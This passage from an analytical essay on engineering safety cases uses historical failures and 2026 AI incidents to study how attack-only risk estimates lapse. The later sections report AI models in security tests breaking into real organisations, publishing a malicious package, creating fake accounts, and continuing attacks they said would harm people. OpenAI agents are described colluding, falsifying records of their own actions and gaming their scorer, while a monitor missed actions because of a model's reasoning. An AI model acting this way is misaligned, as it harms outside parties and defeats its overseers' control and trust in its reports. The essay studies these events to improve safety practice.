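Some evidence suggests a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Unlike the records of real attacks, this trial had a comparison group. The result suggests that advice from a model doesn't easily replace hands-on practice, which matters for any attack that involves soldering, wiring or chemistry. But the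 models dated from mid-2025, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation that included sham job interviews. They also hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the use of this tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. A safety case author who concentrates on AI could therefore overlook the easiest route of attack.

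Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", but in AISI's tests the model broke into a network that AISI calls hardened in every completed run. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by the word, since AISI's network had automatic protection but no security staff. A safety case that calls a system hardened should list the defences, including who watches the alarms and at what hours.

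Defenders can use the same models, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. With HAWK, the defence benefited first. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before anyone had deployed the scheme. The designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com.

Equipment already in service is harder to fix. Anthropic reports that the people who check and repair software flaws are struggling to keep up with the number that models find. AI might have found the flaw in the American train brake link sooner, but the twenty-year delay came after somebody had reported it. Defenders' use of AI will probably increase the effort needed to attack products that are still in design or can be updated remotely, but it will do much less for a crane receiver that somebody has to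 replace by hand.

The terminal can at least test how vulnerable it is to an attacker using AI by giving an AI agent a spare receiver, the manuals and a programmable radio. It should isolate the test, because agents in one of AISI's evaluations took action against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### When the estimate expires

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The most direct consequence for an effort estimate is that it goes out of date sooner.

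The crane's claim lapses on 31 December 2028, and AISI's figures give a rough check on that date. Thirty working days of eight hours make 240 hours. Suppose that in May 2026 the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 12 hours, the longest that AISI had. A task of 240 hours is 20 times as long, which is 4.3 doublings away:

- If the length doubles every 4.7 months, models reach 240 hours around the start of 2028.
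- If it doubles every 8 months, they get there in spring 2029.

The date in the claim therefore holds only at the slower rate, which AISI has already replaced with a faster one. Adding 4 to 7 months for open-weight models to catch up moves the faster estimate only to the summer of 2028.

This calculation extrapolates the trend far beyond the tasks AISI has tested, and AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. Progress may also be slower on radio hardware than on software. But the calculation also makes the crane look safer than it is, because it counts a model as capable only once it succeeds 80% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and a model that does half of the work already makes the 30-day estimate too high.

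Redoing the estimate once a year is therefore too seldom. If an evaluator had tried GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy when it came out in July, the result would have suggested that the network was beyond AI. In mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time. Six months is a more reasonable maximum, but even that could use up most of the warning that an owner gets between the first success by a closed model and the arrival of a similar open-weight one. So the claim also needs triggers that bring the review forward:

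1. A developer announces that a model has crossed a higher threshold for hacking. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November 2026, so an estimate from before then is due for review.
2. An evaluator reports that a model has completed a test similar to the attack in the claim. For industrial equipment, the first solution of Cooling Tower would have counted. It came from a new version of an existing model, so waiting for new product names is not enough.
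3. An open-weight model matches the model that the estimate assumed. The author should then remove any effort that came from refusals, monitoring or account bans.
4. Somebody publishes an attack on a product with similar parts. An agent can adapt a published attack to a related product much faster than most people could.

A reviewer can apply these triggers only if the safety case records which model and version the testers used, what budget they had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how skilled the person directing it was. A statement that the testers used AI isn't enough for the reviewer to tell whether a new model makes the result obsolete.

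If the new estimate for the crane comes out below 30 days, the terminal can lower the figure in the claim or make the attack harder in a way that AI doesn't undo. A 64-bit authentication code is still a good choice, because the receiver controls how fast an attacker can guess, however capable the attacker's model is. AI has also made little progress against AES, the standard cipher that such a code might use. Mythos Preview's best attack works only on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds of scrambling, and it needs an impossible 2^105 chosen messages. The software around the cipher is a likelier weak point, and the terminal's next round of testing should start there, because Mythos Preview has found exploitable mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries.

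## Hazards assessed as accidents and then caused on purpose

The crane is invented, but its safety case is meant to prevent a problem that has occurred in real systems. Engineers assessed a hazard as an accident, and years later somebody caused it on purpose or showed that they could. Most of these engineers judged reasonably given the threats of their time. Later owners and regulators often had warnings that the original engineers did not.

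### An airliner and two towers

In early 1964, during the design of the World Trade Center in New York, engineers analysed what would happen if a Boeing 707 hit one of the towers, although building codes did not require this. There was a precedent in 1945, when a bomber lost in fog flew into the Empire State Building, which stayed up.

It is hard to tell what the analysis showed, because accounts of it conflict. A document from the Port Authority, which developed the towers, gives a speed of 600 miles per hour and a possible impact at the 80th floor. A federal study in 2002 described the assumed aircraft as lost in fog, low on fuel and flying at landing speed, about 180 miles per hour. At 600 miles per hour the same aircraft has 11 times as much energy. The calculation might settle the matter, but NIST's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (2006) reports that investigators could not find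 any record of the criteria or method.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew a Boeing 767 into each tower of the World Trade Center. Both towers survived the impact and then collapsed within two hours. NIST explains that the impact knocked fireproofing off the steel and that fire then weakened the exposed floors and columns. The sagging floors pulled the outer columns inward until one face of each tower failed.

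The 1964 analysis of an airliner hitting the World Trade Center did not consider the fire. It was therefore incomplete even as an assessment of an accident, since an accidental crash would also start a fire. Leslie Robertson, one of the towers' structural engineers, later wrote that little was known at the time about fires of this kind. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but the owner could still have recorded that the result covered only the impact.

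The hijackers also created conditions that an accident would rarely produce. They took aircraft that had just left for California with plenty of fuel, and hit both towers within 17 minutes. If each tower were hit by accident once in 1,000 years on average, and the collisions were independent, both would be hit within an hour of each other about once in four billion years.

In 1964 there was little reason to plan for a suicidal hijacker. In 1972, when the steel of the World Trade Center towers was already up, hijackers threatened to crash an American airliner into a research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1993 terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. After that, nobody could assume that the towers would not be a target, but strengthening them once they were finished would have been far harder than changing the design before construction.

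### The rule for new reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to the 2001 attacks with a requirement for new reactors. *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) requires each applicant to assess what the impact of a large commercial aircraft would do to its reactor design. The applicant must show that, with less reliance on operators, the core stays cooled or the containment stays intact. A similar condition applies to the spent fuel.

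Like the design basis threat, the assessment assumes the attack happens, however rare it may be. But World Nuclear News' *US nuclear rule for aircraft impact* points out that the impact remains "beyond-design-basis", meaning it is outside the set of events that determine the plant's basic safety requirements. The rule is a compromise between ignoring the attack and treating it like an ordinary design accident.

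The requirement may soon lapse. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports that the NRC has given it a conditional end date in response to an executive order on energy regulation, having withdrawn an earlier attempt after significant adverse comments. Avi-Go's *NRC Sets April 2027 Sunset Date for Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* gives the date as 8 April 2027. If the rule ends then, the evidence for reactors already assessed will remain, but the reviewer of a later design would have to check whether anyone had done the analysis.

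### A shutdown system with an intruder inside

The calculation for the pressure vessel counted the automatic shutdown as a separate barrier that fails one time in 100. Chemical plants rely on this separation. One widely used shutdown controller, Schneider Electric's Triconex, runs three processors and compares their results. If each processor is wrong one time in 1,000, and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong at the same time about three times in a million. Malware that infects all three can make them all wrong every time.

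In 2017 intruders put malware, now called Triton, into the Triconex safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, call it the first reported cyberattack on a safety system of this type. The intruders apparently made a mistake in their code, which set off the controller's integrity check and revealed them. Because the check was designed to detect faults, a reviewer can't assume it would reveal an attacker whose code had none.

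StJohn-Green and Wetherill think that anyone who invests heavily in disabling a safety system probably has a larger goal, such as causing a major accident.

The usual reliability calculation assumes that faults are random and independent, that the system doesn't materially change, and that its operators are honest. At this plant, isolation failed first, because the intruders could reach the safety controllers over a network. The plant had also left a physical key switch on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming. Turning the key out of that position would have taken little effort, and no remote attacker could have turned it back. But this protection would have depended on somebody remembering to reset the key after each maintenance job.

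The plant had a warning in June 2017, two months before the attack was discovered, when an earlier shutdown occurred. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the attack, later said that this shutdown had looked like an ordinary equipment fault. In an accident log, it would have counted as another safe trip. There had also been more general warnings. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues published their argument for combining safety and security, and the process industry's standard had required a security assessment since 2016, but neither helped a plant that engineers had already built and connected.

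Afterwards, at least one vendor reissued guidance against leaving a safety system permanently connected to the control network. StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that recommended designs had shown both systems on the same network. They also question vendors who justify selling combined control and safety systems by claiming that the two parts are independent enough. That claim depends on guesses about undiscovered weaknesses and what attackers could do with them.

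They recommend that the hazard analysis team check that a hacker can't start the events on the existing list, and also reconsider conditions it had dismissed as not credible. For example, an attacker might make pumps oscillate while the sensors give false readings.

### Memory errors that somebody can aim

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. As manufacturers packed the cells more tightly, heavy use of one row of cells could flip some of the bits in neighbouring rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel, caused these errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. The effect became known as Rowhammer.

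Rowhammer memory errors seemed manageable as a reliability problem, because ordinary programs rarely use memory in a way that triggers them. But Kim and colleagues warned that somebody could probably turn the errors into an attack. In March 2015, less than a year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien at Google used them to take control of a whole computer from a program with no special privileges.

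Many servers use error-correcting memory, which typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but three can go undetected. If each bit in a 72-bit word independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between two checks, the chance of three flips in the same word is about 6 in 10^23. This figure doesn't apply when an attacker concentrates the errors in one word. In 2018 researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that they could bypass error correction on real servers.

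Manufacturers built protection into the next generation of memory, DDR4, and in 2020 researchers still produced errors in 13 of 42 modules. Two results from 2025 extended the problem to newer hardware:

- A team at the University of Toronto attacked the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. One flipped bit was enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which the attack had not defeated.
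- Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google produced errors in all 15 of the DDR5 modules they tested, which came from one manufacturer. On a desktop computer they gained full control in as little as 109 seconds, despite error correction inside the memory chips.

The designers of error-correcting memory had a sound argument about scattered errors, and it still holds for such errors. But they assumed that errors in different bits were independent, and that assumption failed. Isolation between programs failed with it, because one program could change another's data.

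This matters most to a safety case when a machine runs code from several sources. The crane's receiver runs only its manufacturer's software, so an attacker would first need a way to run something on it. Customers who share a cloud server's memory can already run their own code there. If the server's safety case cites a rate of memory errors from field records, the author should state that the rate assumes no customer is trying to cause errors.

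### Twenty years of warnings about a train brake

The radio link on American freight trains was introduced to replace the caboose, the crew's car at the end of the train. *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability* (Stephens, 2025) describes a device that reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if the train's status changes. A checksum was a sensible way to protect these messages against noise. When railways introduced the devices in the 1980s, forging a message would probably have taken specialized radio equipment. By 2025, according to Neil Smith, hardware costing less than $500 was enough.

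The railways' trade association had received its first report of the weakness in 2005. It replied publicly to Smith in 2016. As evidence, Tom Farmer, its assistant vice president for security, told Morris (2016), in *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities*, that the freight industry had never had a derailment caused by a cyberattack. He also said that a national laboratory had been working with the industry for almost five years, but he was answering a question about tests of a different system, positive train control. He confirmed that there were no formal network security standards for the whole industry.

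Laboratory tests would have been better evidence than the derailment record if they had covered the brake link and included attempts to forge a command.

Smith raised the matter again in 2024. By his account, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the association's director of information security decided it was "not that big of a deal" because the devices and their protocol were at the end of their life. The association did not respond to the outlet's request for comment, so this is only Smith's side. "End of life" can be a good reason not to repair a device if there is a date for removing it, but without one the weakness remains for as long as the replacement takes.

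CISA's July 2025 advisory applies to every version of the protocol. It describes the attack as having low complexity, although Chris Butera of the same agency said that it takes deep knowledge and specialized equipment. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because low complexity in CISA's scoring system means roughly that the attacker doesn't have to overcome special obstacles at the target, not that a beginner could carry out the attack. In 404 Media's *Hackers Can Remotely Trigger the Brakes on American Trains*, Smith said that the necessary knowledge was already on the internet and that "AI could even build it for you".

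In August 2025 CISA removed Hitachi from the advisory's list of affected manufacturers. In two updates in September it added DPS Electronics and named ten specific devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS. CISA's recommended defences include firewalls and virtual private networks, which help protect equipment on a computer network but don't stop somebody with a radio near the track. Siemens says no software fix is planned for existing devices and that it can't offer countermeasures for its own products, because the weakness is in the protocol.

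The remaining solution is to replace the devices. In April 2025 the association chose a new protocol developed by Ondas, and Ondas (2025) expected upgrades to begin in 2026. But in March 2026 Ondas (2026) said it expected complete specifications by the end of the year and products in 2027. Ondas sells the technology, so its dates may be optimistic. Each device will keep accepting forged commands until a railway replaces it, and about 45,000 of these devices are at the ends of trains.

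Security may not be the main reason for the replacement either. Ondas's 2025 announcement mainly emphasizes reliable communication over longer trains and mentions better security as one of several benefits. The association's July 2025 statement, which Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* quotes in full, has a similar emphasis. If a safety case relies on a planned replacement to remove a weakness, its author should check that the new design requires authentication and that the project would continue if its commercial benefits disappeared.

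### Emergency stops in Poland

Polish train radios have an emergency function that makes nearby trains brake. A driver who sees an obstacle has only seconds to warn others, so the designers made the signal easy to send and did not require authentication. This was a good choice for preventing accidents, because a false stop normally just delays trains, while rejecting a real warning can kill people.

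In August 2023 somebody broadcast the emergency stop signal when there was no emergency and disrupted 20 trains. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attack used a cheap device. Nobody was hurt, and the brakes worked as intended. Police arrested two Polish citizens. The safety argument had addressed the risk of trains failing to stop, not the risk of someone using the signal to halt the railway.

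People in Poland had reason to expect such an attack. In 2008, police in Łódź said that a 14-year-old had built a remote control that could switch the city's tram points. Four trams derailed and passengers were injured. The teenager had no government backing and little money, and apparently did it for fun. Poland's railways were already planning to move to encrypted digital radio at the time of the 2023 attack, but the old function was still in use.

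### Which assumption failed, and who could have known

| Case | What the accident evidence covered | What failed | Earlier sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | One airliner hitting a tower, without the fire | Lack of motive | A hijackers' threat in 1972, the bombing of 1993 |
| Triton | Random faults in a shutdown controller | Isolation, then independence | Published warnings from 2013, a puzzling shutdown in June 2017 |
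| Rowhammer | Scattered memory errors | Independence of the errors, isolation between programs | A warning in the 2014 paper itself |
| US train brake link | Radio noise | High cost of equipment | A report to the industry in 2005 |
| Polish train stops | Trains failing to stop | Lack of motive, high cost of equipment | The tram derailments of 2008 |

These cases can't show how often an attack-only claim fails, because each was listed only after somebody attacked the system or found a way to. Many other systems have presumably run for decades with the same assumptions and no trouble. The American brake link could still turn out to be one of them, since CISA knew of no attacks when it last updated its advisory.

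The cost of equipment is the easiest of these assumptions to monitor. Anyone can look up the price of a programmable radio, so an author can write a price limit into the claim in advance. To check isolation, someone has to inspect the system, including the position of a key. Independence is harder to monitor, because a plant can run normally for years after a new cable has connected two barriers. A change in motive usually first appears in an attack on somebody else, and the owner has to decide whether it is relevant to their own system.

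It also matters who had been warned. The engineers of 1964 and the designers of the first brake links had no specific report to act on, but their successors did. Memory manufacturers responded to the 2014 findings with new protections, though researchers later defeated many of them. The railways had a harder problem because tens of thousands of devices must all use the same protocol, but this explains a slow replacement better than it explains two decades without a firm date.

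A reviewer can therefore ask when somebody last assessed the hazard and when somebody last looked for reports of people causing it on purpose. For the crane, the terminal could keep a short log of published attacks on similar remotes, recording who decided whether each one applied and why. The Polish tram case would belong in the log, even though it didn't involve a crane.

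## Attack-like harm with no attacker

Safety engineers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that only an attacker could cause a harm and leaving it to the security plan, when it could also happen without an attack. In 2024, a security company's routine update crashed millions of computers in one morning, which sounds like the work of a hostile state.

### One file, 8.5 million computers

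CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack patterns. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows machines around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file used 21 fields, but part of the program supplied only 20 values. When the program looked for the twenty-first, it read memory past the end of the supplied values, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

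CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed kept crashing whenever they restarted, and somebody had to repair them by hand.

The mismatch had existed for months. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of file in March, and several earlier files had worked. But all of them accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to look for it and none of these trials could reveal the fault. An automated checker then passed the July file because it was also built on the assumption that 21 values would be there, and CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

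If each of those 8.5 million machines were down for one hour a year, at random times, about 970 would be down at any given moment. An estimate that assumed independent failures would therefore have made a simultaneous crash look impossible without an attacker to coordinate it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million.

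The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order against Knight. A technician installing new code had missed one of the eight servers that sent out orders. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a different trading function. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so on the missed server the setting still switched it on. The function should have stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested the function afterwards.

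Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

### How access took the place of intent

To cause either of these events, an outsider would have had to break in, gain the right to run code or place trades, and stay there long enough to do damage. An effort score measures these obstacles. They didn't apply to CrowdStrike's file or Knight's old function, because CrowdStrike's customers had given Falcon deep access to Windows and Knight had authorised its own servers to trade. A safety case could have correctly rated both harms "very low" for feasibility and still left out the most likely cause.

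An attacker also deliberately picks a harmful action from many harmless ones. Privileged access makes that selection less necessary because a larger share of the possible actions are harmful. Windows closes an ordinary program that reads the wrong piece of memory, but the whole machine stops when software in the core of the operating system makes the same mistake. So a mistake by privileged software has a fair chance of causing harm that an outsider would have to plan.

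Security measures can increase this risk. Falcon had deep access so that it could catch attackers, and CrowdStrike sent out its files quickly because attackers move quickly. Anyone who moves a harm from the accident budget to the security plan should therefore check whether the plan adds a new way for that harm to happen by accident.

The crane's manufacturer might send a faulty update to all 40 receivers and start all 40 hoists. The claim allows one unexplained start in 10,000 crane-years, so this single update would cause as many starts as the claim allows the terminal's 40 cranes in 10,000 years. It would be easy to update one crane first and wait a week before updating the rest.

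### Attacks that reached something else

In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread across the internet. It sent copies of itself to random addresses and did nothing else. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that it infected 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and peaked at 55 million attempts a second. It chose from about 4.3 billion addresses, so at that rate each one would receive an attempt about every 78 seconds on average.

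The worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told other plants that it had come in through a contractor's connection that bypassed Davis-Besse's firewall. Its traffic disabled a display of the reactor's safety readings for almost five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the analogue backups kept working. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before the worm appeared.

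Whoever wrote Slammer had presumably never heard of Davis-Besse, so an analyst who asked who would want to blind the plant's operators, and how capable they were, would not have thought of this worm. Counting broken displays would not have revealed it either. But the worm reached the plant at random and did not adapt to its defences, so engineers can reasonably estimate how often such malware turns up and count it toward the accident rate, as the crane's claim does. They can't treat failures of the plant's computers as independent, though, because one worm can stop every machine with the same flaw.

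The WebKit project, which develops the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, had a stranger accident in 2017. Many programs tell files apart by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With SHA-1, a common method at the time, two different files have the same fingerprint by chance about once in 10^48 pairs. Even in a collection of a billion files, the chance of any match is about one in 3 × 10^30. There was therefore an extremely strong case for relying on SHA-1 to avoid accidental matches.

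In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding them had taken more than nine quintillion computations. About a day later, a WebKit developer added both files to the project's repository to test that the browser could handle them safely. The repository used SHA-1 to avoid storing the same contents twice, so it mixed the files up and stopped working properly. The developer wanted to improve security and did not know the test would break anything.

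The probability of a chance match was still correct, but it applied to files drawn at random. The developer used a pair that the researchers had already searched for, and once they had published it, anyone could run into the match by accident. When somebody publishes a working attack, an attack-only claim should therefore lapse both in its estimate of the effort an attack needs and in its estimate of the accident rate. If a researcher posts a recording that makes a crane's hoist start, the effort needed drops to almost nothing, and the accident rate also goes up, because a technician may play the recording near a working crane to see what it does.

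### Four security tests that reached real companies

At WebKit, the search was over before the accident happened. In 2026, AI models did the searching themselves.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the network connection. The model had internet access, although its instructions said it did not.

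- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked the company, and in the most aggressive one it copied user data and deleted an account.
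- An internal research model got into a system that had nothing to do with the test, then concluded that the system was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then entered an outside system and read one person's private information.

Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests. It found no sign that the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done.

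Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Until July, anyone who relied on a lack of complaints would have concluded that no intrusion had happened.

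### Why Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. This was a sensible first reading, because the models had been given false information about their surroundings, had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own.

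A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two faults in the models, in addition to the operational failure. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that what Claude had written did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed.

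The Mythos 5 case changed the interpretation most. Researchers took the responses the model had received from outside systems and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole explanation. Only a flat statement that the machine it was about to contact was on the public internet stopped the model from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated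 way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

The fact that the research model stopped also looks less reassuring now. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about one time in 18.

The July reading holds up best for Opus 4.7, which wrote that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. It touched the company's system in about 69% of runs. A notice that access was not permitted cut that to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A clear rule at the start might well have prevented that incident.

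These reruns have weaknesses. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, and each rerun began partway through a record that already contained bad behaviour. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. They found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so if misalignment means knowingly acting against the developer's intentions, this is a borderline case. For a safety case, it matters more that the harmful behaviour continued when the excuse for it became weaker.

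Biased reasoning also undermined a second barrier. Anthropic runs monitors that read a model's actions and reasoning afterwards and flag dangerous behaviour. The monitor it tested flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A developer who multiplies the chance that a model misbehaves by the chance that the monitor misses it would be assuming that the two are independent, which they were not here.

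### How often newer models do the same

To find out whether later models would behave better, Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

These percentages are not accident rates. The program that ran the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the figures, and nobody knows how often real work gives a model an impossible task and unclear limits. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that either the surroundings or the people in them were fake, so the experiment can't show how often a model would do the same to a target it described as entirely real.

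The ranking is more useful than the percentages, since Mythos 5 also did worse than the two later models when Anthropic tested them on ordinary programming jobs that they could finish only by leaving a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to leave in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried even more often than Mythos 5. These results suggest that the problem isn't limited to hacking exercises.

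### Incidents without a misconfigured link

If a wrong setting had been the whole problem, checking the settings would solve it. Two other cases show that it wasn't.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's acceptance. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, and that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

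Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed that attack in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more signs that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the researchers tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

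So a model's answers to questions about safety are poor evidence of what it will do several hours into a difficult task. A safety case that cites such answers should also report what the model did when it had the chance to act.

In the OpenAI case, the models broke out of a sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week in July when this led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

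Unlike the Claude models, these agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies was unrelated to their assignment, and most continued. A handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did.

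METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts are estimates, but still the most independent evidence about any of these incidents. METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, and AISI is giving METR access to its transcripts.

OpenAI has since confirmed another case, in which agents left about 18,000 messages for one another on a little-known German website, according to Infosecurity Magazine. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covers an incident involving Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covers one involving Google.

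### An accidental opening and a deliberate search

In the Anthropic incidents, a machine did the searching and used an opening that had arisen by accident. Neither half of an attack-only claim describes this combination well, and the same is true of the crane's scheduling program.

Suppose a test environment has 200 settings that keep it sealed, and engineers get each one wrong one time in 1,000, independently of the others. Someone who happens to rely on a single setting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it open. A program that tries all 200 will find at least one opening in 18% of environments, because

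1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The engineers' error rate is the same in both cases, but the search makes the result 180 times more likely.

If a model that finds an opening uses it to do harm 82% of the time, about 15% of environments would lead to harm. With a rate of 33%, the figure would be 6%. If the engineers kept the first model but made a tenth as many mistakes, it would be 1.6%. These numbers are invented except for the 82% and 33%, which are replication rates that were never meant for this purpose. The example still shows why an author should estimate the openings and the model's behaviour separately. Engineers can measure openings by inspecting environments, but nobody yet has a reliable rate for the behaviour. The cautious course is to assume that the model will find and use any opening, much as the design basis threat assumes that the attackers come.

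Accidents also gave the models a reason to search. Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target by mistake. The research model couldn't reach its target, Opus 4.7 had failed to find the data in the right place, and many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. With a persistent model, an impossible task can be the first step toward an intrusion, but a hazard analysis would normally record it as a harmless fault because the worst result seems to be a wasted run.

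Anthropic's current rules for outside testers address both kinds of accident. Before every evaluation, testers should check that the environment is sealed and that the task is possible. They should state what is off limits and monitor the run as it happens. They should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access", because a wrong setting can make a description false.

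But an order alone does not reliably prevent harm. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a rule at the top of the instructions would have been very far back in the context.

The crane's scheduling program could end up in the same position. Suppose a broken sensor reports that a container is still on the ground after the crane has moved it. The program can't complete the job, so it tries other commands, and an installer has left a maintenance connection open. The terminal's records would show a sensor fault and a forgotten connection, each of which had happened dozens of times before without hurting anyone.

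### Krueger's objection

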